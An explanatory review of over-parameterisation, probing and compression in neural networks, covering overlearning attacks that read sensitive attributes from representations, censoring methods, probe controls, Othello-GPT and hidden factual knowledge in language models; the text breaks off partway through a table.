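# Over-parameterisation and latent knowledge: why neural networks learn more than their task, and what compression does about it

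## The basic terms: spare parameters, latent features and compression

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small neural network to tell men from women in photographs of faces, using no other labels. They could then predict the person's race from the network's internal activations with about 62% accuracy, compared with about 43% for always guessing the most common group.

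A neural network is a series of layers that perform simple numerical operations, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs are close to the answers in a set of examples. This procedure does not limit the network to learning the one property that the labels name. A latent feature is a property of the input that someone can read from the activations although the task does not require it, such as race in the gender classifier. Latent features matter for privacy because anyone who sees the activations may learn more than the output reveals. They are also relevant to what a developer actually removes when shrinking a model.

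### How many parameters are too many

Researchers use "over-parameterised" in several senses, and these can disagree about the same network.

The simplest measure of over-parameterisation compares the number of parameters with the number of training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks with 1.2 to 1.7 million weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, all small colour photographs, in ten classes. That is 24 to 35 weights per image. To see what networks with so many weights could fit, they replaced the labels with random ones. The networks still reproduced over 99% of the training labels, but scored about 10% on new images, which is chance with ten classes. The paper also shows how to construct a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that reproduces any labelling of n points in d dimensions.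 For 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, that is about 103,000 weights.

In a stricter sense, a network is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its data exactly. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule of thumb for this threshold, which is the number of examples times the number of outputs. For 4,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, the threshold is 40,000 parameters, which a network with one hidden layer reaches at about 50 hidden units. For ImageNet, with about a million photographs in a thousand classes, it is about a billion, more than many networks trained on it have. A network with 25 million weights would have about 25 for each photograph and still fall far short. The rule is loose, however. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with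 well under a billion weights to reproduce 95% of a million random ImageNet labels.

Other studies compare two networks and call the wider one over-parameterised. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) start from a wide network and shrink the width of every layer, meaning its number of units, by the same factor. The number of weights between two layers is the product of their widths, so a network with an eighth of the width has roughly a sixty-fourth of the weights. ResNet-18, which they test, has about 11 million weights, and at an eighth of its width it would still have about 170,000 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The narrow network would count as under-parameterised relative to the wide one, even though it has more weights than training images. Results from these studies therefore describe the difference between wider and narrower networks,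 and need not hold at the point where a network first becomes able to fit its data.

In the sense most useful for compression, a network is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. This sense is useful because one might hope to remove the extra parameters with little loss of performance.

By that standard, many large language models are not over-parameterised. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style networks on random sequences, which can only be memorised, and measured a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their example is a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens (fragments of words), or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that text. The figure depends on the set-up.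 *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for much smaller transformers, but this is how much those networks did store, not the most they could. With either figure, the 8-billion-parameter model's storage is far smaller than its training text.

The imbalance is common. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table that runs to July 2025, lists 214 tokens per parameter for Llama 3-70B. For Kimi K2, which uses only a fraction of its weights on any one token, it lists 15.5 tokens per parameter overall and 484 per active parameter. A language model can be far too small to memorise its corpus yet far larger than any single skill requires, in which case its parameters are spare relative to the skill but not to the training data.

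Belkin and colleagues showed that as a model grows, its test error often falls, rises as the model starts to fit noise, then falls again once the model is large enough to fit every training example. They named this pattern double descent. Textbooks had long described only the first fall and the rise, and taught that a model with room to memorise its examples would do badly on new ones. The error peaks near the threshold size at which an exact fit first becomes possible, because almost no alternative solutions exist at that size and the model must bend sharply to hit every point. A larger model has many possible exact fits, and training tends to find a smooth one. In an illustration by Belkin and colleagues with ten data points, the fitted coefficients had a norm (roughly, their overall size) of about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is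 Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes double descent as the result of flexibility combined with a soft preference for simple solutions, and reproduces it with linear models. In the experiments of *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 28% near the threshold to 72% for the largest network. But a larger model is not guaranteed to do better. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that ordinary safeguards such as early stopping tend to remove the peak, and that scaling studies of language models generally do not show one.

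### Reading a network and reusing it

We can split a classifier into two parts. The encoder E turns an input x into a vector of numbers, z = E(x), and the classifier proper, C, turns that vector into a prediction, so the whole network computes C(E(x)). The vector z is the network's representation of the input. In the gender network, the encoder reduces a face from 7,500 numbers (50 × 50 pixels in three colours) to 64. We can also split the network at an earlier layer, so every layer has its own representation.

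Suppose, for simplicity, that the encoder produced three numbers instead of 64, and that for one face they were (2, −1, 0.5). The gender classifier multiplies each number by its weight, say (1, 0, 0), and adds the results. The last two numbers have zero weight, so they don't affect the score, which is 2. A score above zero means "woman".

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the representation also records whether the person wears glasses. She freezes the encoder, runs a few thousand labelled faces through it, and fits three new weights to the resulting vectors. If the fit gives (0, −1, 1), the face above scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which counts as "glasses". This small classifier is called a probe. If it is more accurate than guessing on faces that were not in its training data, that is evidence that the property can be read from the representation. *Understanding intermediate layers using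 linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes that use only a weighted sum. In language models, researchers typically fit one probe after each layer. *LPASS* (2025), for example, describes predicting the number of lines in a piece of code from the model's hidden states.

Probes are deliberately small because a large one may learn the task from its own training data, and a high score would then reflect the probe more than the encoder. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) sets out this concern. A linear probe for 64 units and four categories has 260 weights (64 × 4, plus an offset for each category). The probe is meant to measure how easily a property can be decoded. An encoder cannot add information about a face that the photograph lacked, but it can rearrange what was there so that a weighted sum is enough to decode the property.

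To reuse the network, the researcher again attaches a new classifier, or head, to the representation, but also lets training change the encoder. In the example, this fine-tuning might move the representation of the same face from (2, −1, 0.5) to (1.4, −2, 1.1). If the head's weights stayed the same, the score would rise from 1.5 to 3.1, though in practice they change too. Transfer is the reused network's gain over an otherwise identical network that starts from random weights and trains on the same new examples.

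### Readable, usable, capable

Studies of latent knowledge make three kinds of claim, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Information is readable if a probe can find it, even if the network doesn't use it. In the toy classifier, the gender score stays at 2 whatever the last two numbers are, yet the probe depends entirely on them. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared training tasks that required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a sentence or whether its subject is singular, with tasks that did not. Probing accuracy was similar in both cases. Belinkov reviews this and other limits of the method in *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

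Transfer is the usual measure of whether a network can use the information to learn a new task. A gain shows that the trained weights are a better starting point than random ones, but the reason may be general, such as good detectors for edges and textures, and have little to do with the property the researcher is studying. More fine-tuning also makes it harder to attribute the new skill to the old weights. They presumably account for most of a skill learned from ten examples, but if the network was fine-tuned on a million, the skill may have come from the new data.

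A capability is something the model itself does. It is latent if the model does not do it by default but does so after a suitable prompt or a little further training. If a probe can separate true from false sentences using a language model's activations, then truth is readable from those activations, but the model might still give false answers under every prompt anyone tries. Showing that the model has the capability requires getting true answers from the model itself. Failing to get them is weak evidence that the capability is absent, because a better prompt or a few more training steps might have worked.

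### What the intended task is

A classifier's labels define its intended task, so anything else a probe finds in the network is latent by definition. Nobody gave the gender network race labels, so its training objective contained no term for race.

A language model's first and longest training stage has no such boundary. The objective is to predict the next token in all of its training text, which includes chemistry, court judgments, chess games and insults. Learning the rules of chess helps the model predict game records, so the objective rewards it even if no one at the developer thought about chess. "Nobody trained it to do that" is therefore usually false of a language model if "trained" refers to the objective, though it may well be true if it refers to what the developer had in mind. Later training stages turn the text predictor into an assistant that should answer some requests and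 refuse others, so what the developer wants becomes much narrower than the original objective.

Morris and colleagues instead count whatever a model has learned about the process that generates the data as intended, and whatever it retains about the particular training set as unintended. If the value of 2<sup>100</sup> appeared in the training text, a model that gives the right answer may have stored that string or may be able to calculate it, and only storage counts as unintended. This definition works for measuring memorisation, but it does not settle whether the developer wanted a general skill, such as writing malicious code. For language models, then, a latent capability is best judged against the behaviour the developer asks for, with the training objective as a separate and much broader standard.

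### Three ways to make a network smaller

Compression means cutting the storage or computation that a trained network needs. *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (O'Neill, 2020) treats pruning, quantisation and distillation as separate families. A unit with six incoming weights is enough to show how the first two differ. Suppose the weights are 0.9, −0.02, 0.4, 0.01, −0.7 and 0.03. If all six inputs equal 1, the unit's output is the sum of the weights, 0.62.

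Pruning removes weights, commonly those closest to zero, which here leaves 0.9, 0.4 and −0.7. The output becomes 0.6, and the sparsity, the share of weights removed, is 50%. The output changes little for this input, but it can change more for others. If only the second input is active, with a value of 20, the output goes from −0.4 to 0. Developers can also delete whole units, which is easier to take advantage of on ordinary hardware. Recovery training usually follows, adjusting the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones.

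Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Three bits allow eight values, such as the multiples of 0.3 from −1.2 to 0.9. Rounding the six weights to this grid gives 0.9, 0, 0.3, 0, −0.6 and 0, and the output is again 0.6. Storage falls from 96 bits, at 16 per weight, to 18, plus a few to record the grid. The weights that rounded to zero are still stored, and further training could change them again. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the stored bits seem to hold little information. This may help to explain why coarse rounding often does little harm.

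Distillation produces another network. A teacher that sees a photograph of a cat might assign 0.70 to "cat", 0.25 to "lynx" and 0.05 to "lorry". An ordinary label would contain only "cat". The student trains to reproduce all three numbers, and so also learns that this cat looks rather like a lynx. The student can have fewer layers or a different design altogether, and if it starts from random weights, none of the teacher's weights survive in it. What reaches the student has to pass through the teacher's outputs on the inputs that the developer chose. (Some developers start the student from part of the teacher's weights, in which case this no longer holds.)

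Pruning reduces the number of weights, quantisation reduces their precision, and distillation replaces the entire set. All three tend to work better than one might expect when they start from a large trained network. Zhu and Gupta, whose work O'Neill reviews, found that heavily pruned large networks consistently beat small dense ones, and that a tenfold cut in non-zero weights reduced accuracy very little. Wilson goes further and argues that a larger network, once trained, can often fit into less memory than a smaller one.

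These results concern performance on the intended task, and O'Neill names performance against model size as the main way to evaluate compression. If a pruned gender classifier kept its full accuracy on gender, that measure would be the same whether race became unreadable from its activations or stayed as readable as before.

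## Classifiers that learned attributes nobody asked for

The gender classifier that revealed race was one of seven networks that Song and Shmatikov tested. They call it overlearning when a model trained on a simple objective also learns to recognise sensitive attributes outside that objective. They were concerned about systems that run the first layers of a network on a person's phone and send only the representation to a server, on the assumption that this keeps the original photograph or text private.

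An attacker at the server who has her own labelled examples can train a probe on the representation. In the experiments, she had half as many examples as the original training set contained, and she saw only the last layer before the classifier, where one would expect features to be most specific to the task. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and "guessing" means always naming the most common answer.

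| Data | Task | Task accuracy | Hidden attribute | Guessing | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (faces) | gender | 90.38 | race | 42.52 | 62.18 |
| FaceScrub (faces of 500 people) | gender | 98.77 | identity | 1.42 | 33.65 |
| Places365 (scenes) | indoors or outdoors | 91.41 | type of scene | 1.37 | 31.03 |
| Twitter (posts by 151 users) | author's age | 76.22 | author | 6.93 | 38.46 |
| Yelp (reviews by 137 users) | review score | 57.81 | author | 15.88 | 33.09 |
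| PIPA (photo albums) | identity | 77.34 | whether two heads come from one photo | 68.50 | 87.95 |
| Health (medical records) | whether a mortality index exceeds zero | 84.33 | age band | 16.00 | 32.52 |

Song and Shmatikov also trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race. Racial differences could not have helped this network classify gender, because its training data contained none. A probe for four races still reached between 60.8% and 62.0% accuracy, depending on the race used for training. The features that separate races therefore did not come from racial variety in the training set. They may be general features of faces, or training may have contributed little to them.

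### Were the attributes unrelated to the tasks?

If task and attribute went together in the data, a network could pick up one by learning the other. Song and Shmatikov rule this out with Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. Their values lie between 0.033 and 0.149, with 0.035 for gender and race. (They give none for PIPA.)

The values for identity and scene type look wrong. If each person in FaceScrub has one gender label, identity determines gender completely. The usual formula is V = √(χ² / (n·m)), where χ² measures how far the counts depart from independence, n is the number of examples, and m is one less than the number of categories in the smaller set. With one gender per person, χ² equals n and m is 1, so V should be 1. Calculating m from the larger set instead gives 1/√499, or about 0.045, for the 500 people and 1/√364, or 0.052, for the 365 scene types. The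 published values are 0.044 and 0.052, so the authors probably normalised by the wrong number. The same correction would raise the value for gender and race only to about 0.06, assuming four race categories, so gender and race are close to unrelated. Identity and scene type are finer versions of the task labels, although the authors say their attributes are not.

This does less damage to the result than one might fear. A label with two values can at most double an attacker's chance of guessing something else, since she makes one guess for each value and neither can be right more often than her best guess overall. Knowing the gender would raise her success on identity from 1.42% to 2.84% at most, and knowing whether a scene is indoors would raise her success on its type from 1.37% to 2.74%. The probes reached more than ten times that. (With 200 images of each scene type, one guess should succeed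 0.27% of the time. The reported 1.37% is five times as high, so the scene figures may allow five guesses. The doubling argument holds either way.)

### Re-using the network

Song and Shmatikov also tried re-purposing, in which the attacker fine-tunes the network to predict the attribute. The fine-tuning set was 2% to 10% the size of the original training set, which for race means a few hundred to about two thousand faces. They compared the fine-tuned network with one trained from scratch on the same small set.

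With 2% of the data, the re-purposed network was 13.0 percentage points more accurate at naming the author of a tweet, 7.0 points more accurate on identity and 4.7 points more accurate on race. The largest gain was 15.1 points, for identity with 4% of the data. The paper's claim that re-purposed models "always outperform" the others is contradicted by its own results for the medical records, where the differences were −0.57, 0.22, −1.21, −0.99 and 0.35 points as the data grew from 2% to 10%, an average slightly below zero. The table also gives no spread over repeated runs, so small gains, such as 0.25 points for race with 8% of the data, may be noise.

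In the medical records case, the probe could read age from the network with twice the accuracy of guessing, but the trained weights gave no reliable head start in learning to predict it.

The convolutional layers in the scene and photo-album networks, which detect local patterns in an image, came from a network already trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. A probe that recovers "kitchen" from the indoor/outdoor classifier may therefore be detecting what those layers learned from ImageNet. The gains from re-purposing may also come from ImageNet training if the networks that started from scratch lacked those layers. The face networks were much smaller and had no ImageNet-trained layers, so the race and identity results are better evidence that classifiers learn attributes outside their task.

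Song and Shmatikov never varied the size of a network, so their study cannot show that spare parameters cause overlearning. Showing that would take experiments on width. They suspect that the complexity of the training data causes it.

### Taking an attribute out

Song and Shmatikov tested two ways to train a network not to learn unwanted attributes. They call this censoring.

The adversarial method trains a second classifier, the adversary, alongside the network to predict the attribute from the representation. It also trains the encoder to keep the task accurate while making the adversary fail. A weight, γ, sets how much the adversary's failure counts.

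The information-theoretic way uses mutual information, written I(a, b), which is the average number of bits that knowing a tells us about b. With x for the input, y for the task label, s for the attribute and z for the representation, training maximises an approximation of

I(z, y) − β·I(z, x) − λ·I(z, s).

The first term rewards information about the task, the second penalises information about the input in general, and the third penalises information about the attribute. In the main experiments β was 0.01 and λ was 0.0001.

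Adversarial censoring did poorly, lowering the probe's accuracy on identity only from 33.65% to 30.23%. It lowered accuracy on race to 53.28%, but Song and Shmatikov could reverse most of that drop. They trained a separate network to recognise race, then a small network to convert the censored vectors into the separate network's features. A probe on the converted vectors reached 59.38%. The same procedure gave 40.37% on identity, higher than the ordinary probe's accuracy without censoring. Censoring is unlikely to have added information about identity, so the ordinary probe had probably missed some of what was there.

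Information-theoretic censoring worked much better on some tasks. Accuracy on scene type fell from 31.03% to 2.29%, while accuracy on the indoor/outdoor task fell by 1.59 points, to 89.82%. Conversion raised scene-type accuracy only to 3.10%. An attacker could get up to 2.74% from the indoor/outdoor answer alone, so conversion revealed little more than the network's intended output. Accuracy on identity fell from 33.65% to 10.61%, while gender accuracy fell by about one point. Conversion then raised identity accuracy to 16.40%.

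These numbers fit badly with the paper's statement that overlearning "cannot be prevented" by censoring, though other results in the same table support it. On the photo albums, information-theoretic censoring cut task accuracy from 77.34% to 29.64%, yet the attribute could still be inferred with 82.02% accuracy. Some stronger settings stopped networks from learning their task. Together, the results suggest that these two methods often fail or reduce task accuracy too much, but that one of them succeeded on at least one task with little loss of accuracy.

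Song and Shmatikov also argue that censoring requires a list of attributes and training examples that show them. A developer whose training faces are all White lacks the examples needed to censor race, yet race can still be read from the representation. But the second term of the formula, which contains β, needs no list. Raising β lowered the attacker's accuracy in every information-theoretic model, whereas raising λ, which targets the attribute, had no effect on it for the medical records and the two face datasets. A general limit on what the representation keeps may have accounted for most of the drop in the attacker's accuracy, although too tight a limit also stopped the network from learning its task.

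Censoring one layer does not always protect the others. In the FaceScrub network, censoring only the last layer left re-purposing gains of 1.5 to 7.4 points at the mildest setting, depending on which layer the attacker started from. Censoring the third convolutional layer instead lowered gender accuracy by 0.64 points and left a gain of at most 1.5 points from any layer. At the strongest setting, censoring that layer lowered gender accuracy by 45 points, so preventing re-purposing in this network was possible but took careful tuning.

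Could a better method hide everything except the task? Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, prove that under one assumption it could not. They begin with what the task's answer reveals by itself. In their face data, for example, the label "attractive" correlates with gender, so any service that reports attractiveness also gives away something about gender. They call this fundamental leakage and ask only that the representation Z add little to it. For every attribute S, and with Y as the task label, they require

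Pr(guessing S from Z and Y) / Pr(guessing S from Y alone) ≤ 2<sup>γ</sup>,

where this γ is a limit on leakage and has nothing to do with the adversary's weight. They measure usefulness on the same scale, as the base-2 logarithm of task accuracy divided by the accuracy of guessing. The theorem is that usefulness cannot exceed γ if every label has some chance, however small, of being the right one for every input. Suppose a task has two equally common answers and the representation allows 90% accuracy. Its usefulness is log<sub>2</sub>(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85, so there must be some attribute that the attacker becomes about 1.8 times as likely to guess, or more.

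The theorem is compatible with the success on scene type because it covers every property of the input, including ones nobody would care about, and does not guarantee that any particular one leaks. It also requires uncertain labels. If the photograph fully determines the label, an encoder can output the label and nothing else.

Stadler and colleagues trained networks on one of 12 facial attributes at a time. For every task, they found another attribute whose leakage exceeded the representation's usefulness, measured on the same scale. For instance, a network trained to recognise smiling helped an attacker guess whether the person was White. Censoring the attribute that leaked most reduced its leakage, but another attribute then leaked more. A developer may be able to hide an attribute she can name, but she can't assume that the others are hidden too.

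### The photograph already shows race

There is a general objection to saying that these networks learned the attributes. Let S be the person's race, X the photograph and Z the representation that the encoder computes from it. Then

I(S; Z) ≤ I(S; X).

An encoder cannot add information, a result known formally as the data-processing inequality. Anyone who has the photograph can compute the encoder's output, Z, and make any guess that Z would support. Training on gender could therefore only keep the information about race, lose it, or change how easy it is to read.

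In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) consider BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and measuring that information tells us only about the language, not about BERT. If probing is supposed to measure information, they argue, researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, because a weak one underestimates the amount. Researchers can still study how easily the information can be extracted from the network, but Pimentel and colleagues admit that they have no good definition of ease of extraction.

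Their experiments show how far practice can differ from the theory. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's vectors or those of fastText, which gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. BERT's vectors identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information as fastText's. Yet BERT gave the better result in only five languages, because finite probes trained on finite data did not find all of that information. In Basque, the average uncertainty left about a word's part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 bits with fastText.

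The objection matters less for privacy, because an attacker at the server does not have the photograph and can read race from the vectors whether training put it there or merely left it there. But to show that a network learned an attribute, we need evidence that training made the attribute easier to read than it was before, not just that it can be predicted better than by guessing.

### Controls for a probe

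The most direct control is an untrained network. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used one to study ELMo, an earlier language model that also uses context. They kept its trained vectors for individual words and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. A probe for parts of speech reached 91.3% from the word vectors alone, 95.7% from the random layers and 97.8% from the trained layers. The random layers thus gave about two thirds of the trained layers' improvement over the word vectors, presumably because even random layers mix in information from neighbouring words. Training mattered more for naming types of phrase, where the same three figures were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%.

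Song and Shmatikov report no such comparison. If a probe on an untrained face network reached 55% on race, training on gender would account for about 7 of the 20 points by which their probe beat guessing. If it reached 62%, training would account for none of them. The single-race experiment does not supply the missing comparison, because it too changes only the training faces.

Another worry is that the probe learns the attribute by itself. The probe had two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, or about 50,000 weights, and it learned race from roughly 9,000 faces. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose testing for this with random labels. To check a part-of-speech probe, they assign each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "walk" might count as a preposition in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe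 can only memorise which word has which. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on real tags, at 97.3%, but it also scored 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy to 80.6% on random tags but only to 97.2% on real ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most common way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective.

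Pimentel and colleagues object that judging probes by control tasks penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and that random tags make a task unlike any in real language. The method was misleading in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where a probe that prompts the language model scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it look like the least selective of the probes tested, although the paper's other evidence pointed to the opposite. A representation that encodes a word's identity also carries some information about its random tag, because the word determines the tag. A control task shows what a probe can memorise, which is not necessarily what it did on the real task.

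Voita and Titov suggest measuring effort together with accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to him in as few bits as possible. With 45 possible tags and no probe, each label takes log<sub>2</sub> 45, or about 5.5 bits. In the version that is easier to run, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels this way. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next batch. A label takes few bits if the probe gives it a high probability. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent. The total number of bits, called the description length, is small if the probe becomes accurate after few examples. Another version counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself, and the two versions mostly agree.

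On ELMo's lowest layer, their probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. Description length ranked the two as expected, with 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. It also separates trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy does, since the 97.8% and 95.7% above correspond to 192 and 294 kilobits. But when the task was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the version that includes the probe in the code ranked the second layers wrongly, giving the untrained network a slightly shorter code than the trained one.

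Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for parts of speech, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. Newer studies adapt the idea to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when researchers patch them in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5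 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Recent audits of leakage

Studies of sensitive attributes have used these controls inconsistently. Chhaglani (2026), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, examined four audio encoders that developers use to detect events such as alarms or coughing. Given one two-second clip from each of five speakers, a linear probe identified the speaker in 43% to 72% of new clips, depending on the encoder, compared with 20% by chance. A probe for gender was correct 73% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The simplicity of the probe makes the result more credible, but the study used only 100 clips and did not include an untrained encoder. The same speakers could also appear in the gender probe's training and test clips, so it could get their gender right by recognising the five voices.

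*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) looks for race in the representations of language models that summarise clinical records. It balances five race categories, so that guessing the most common one gains nothing, and adds a larger probe. It also tests attackers who see only the model's output, which helps to separate what the representation leaks from what the summary would reveal anyway. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, also recommends comparison with proxy features, which are other parts of the input that correlate with the attribute. For the medical records in Song and Shmatikov's study, this would mean predicting age directly from the 112 features that the network received. Illnesses vary with age, so those features alone may predict it as well as the network's representation does.

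### An attribute that could not help

With real data, it is hard to be sure that a task does not need a given attribute, so Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy used an artificial task in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. The network received two strings made of the letters a and b and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted a c, which had no connection with the answer, at a random place after the first letter. The network solved the task perfectly, and a probe predicted with 90.3% accuracy whether a string contained a c from the network's representation of it, compared with 50.2% for guessing.

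They also tried to remove the c by adversarial training, at six strengths. The adversary ended up no better than guessing, which would normally count as success, but a new probe trained afterwards detected the c with 94.5% to 100% accuracy, higher than without censoring. An encoder can evidently learn to defeat one adversary while leaving the information readable to another classifier, which may be why adversarial censoring had so little effect in Song and Shmatikov's experiments.

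Their experiments on real sentences show how inherited features can distort a probing result. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When one of these networks started from pretrained word vectors, a probe read the tense of a sentence with 82.48% accuracy, compared with 61.40% when it started from random vectors and 50% for guessing. Most of the probe's accuracy above chance therefore came from the pretrained vectors, just as ImageNet may have supplied the scene features.

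Finally, Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the representation in the artificial task from 10 to 600 units. Accuracy on the task stayed the same, but the probe detected the irrelevant c less accurately in the smaller networks. This is consistent with the idea that spare room lets a network keep things it does not need, since the task requires only one bit from each string. But it is weak evidence that larger networks *learn* more, because this experiment did not include an untrained network either, and a random network with 600 units might also preserve more of its input than one with 10. Each network's size was fixed from the start of training, so the experiment did not test whether shrinking a trained network would remove information about the c.

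## Knowledge in language models that their answers do not show

Because Ravichander and colleagues designed the task, they knew that the letter c was useless to their network. It is much harder to know what is useless to a language model, since almost any fact may help to predict some text. Researchers who report that a language model has learned more than its task usually mean one of three things. The model may compute something that it needs for its predictions but never outputs. It may encode a fact but still answer incorrectly when asked about it. Or it may have a skill that its developer did not set out to produce, such as finding security flaws in software.

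In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One of its units, the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a review was favourable, although the researchers had given the network no sentiment labels. Whether the reviewer liked the product affects which words come next, so tracking it helps the network predict the text.

### A board that the moves imply

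A board game allows a cleaner test, because researchers can work out exactly what the model would need to track. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as "A4", with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. Its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising the games cannot explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

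They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. At the best layer, a probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% of squares. The error was 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained copy, so training had made the board far easier to read. Song and Shmatikov did not have this control.

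Linear probes did much worse, with an error rate of 20.4% at best. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the probes were trained to label discs "black" or "white", while Othello-GPT represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. Suppose one unit is +1 when the disc on E6 belongs to that player and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no fixed weight on this unit can separate black from white, but a single weight can separate "mine" from "yours". With "mine" and "yours" as the disc labels, a linear probe on the same network was right on 99.6% of squares at the best layer, up from 75.0%. Their probes on an untrained network scored about 35%, which is lower than always answering "empty" would score, so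 the earlier baseline is safer to use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested several models and, in some cases, matched their representations to board positions with up to 99% accuracy without labelled pairs.

To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues edited the activations partway through the computation until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from a white disc to a black one. This changes which moves are legal, so they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted the moves wrongly included or left out. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could produce, it was 0.06. Nanda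 and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, by only adding a "mine" or "yours" vector at each layer. These edits show that the model's predictions depend on the board, which a probe alone could not show.

The model's internal representation of the board does not fully explain its predictions. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are more likely to be legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board representation changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model probably combines more than one method.

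Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that training can produce an accurate internal variable that nobody labelled, but weaker evidence that models learn things that don't help with their task. Legal moves depend on the board, so the training objective rewarded tracking it, whereas nothing rewarded the network in the artificial string task for detecting a c.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not state

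A model that answers a question wrongly may lack the fact, or it may encode the fact and fail to produce it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to separate these cases by looking at how a model scores many possible answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and define

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

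They calculate K with several scoring methods. The external methods use only the model's token probabilities, either the probability of generating the answer or the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a linear probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. If the probe gives a higher K than every external method, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

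In one example, researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 9B model which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" both count as correct.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
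| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
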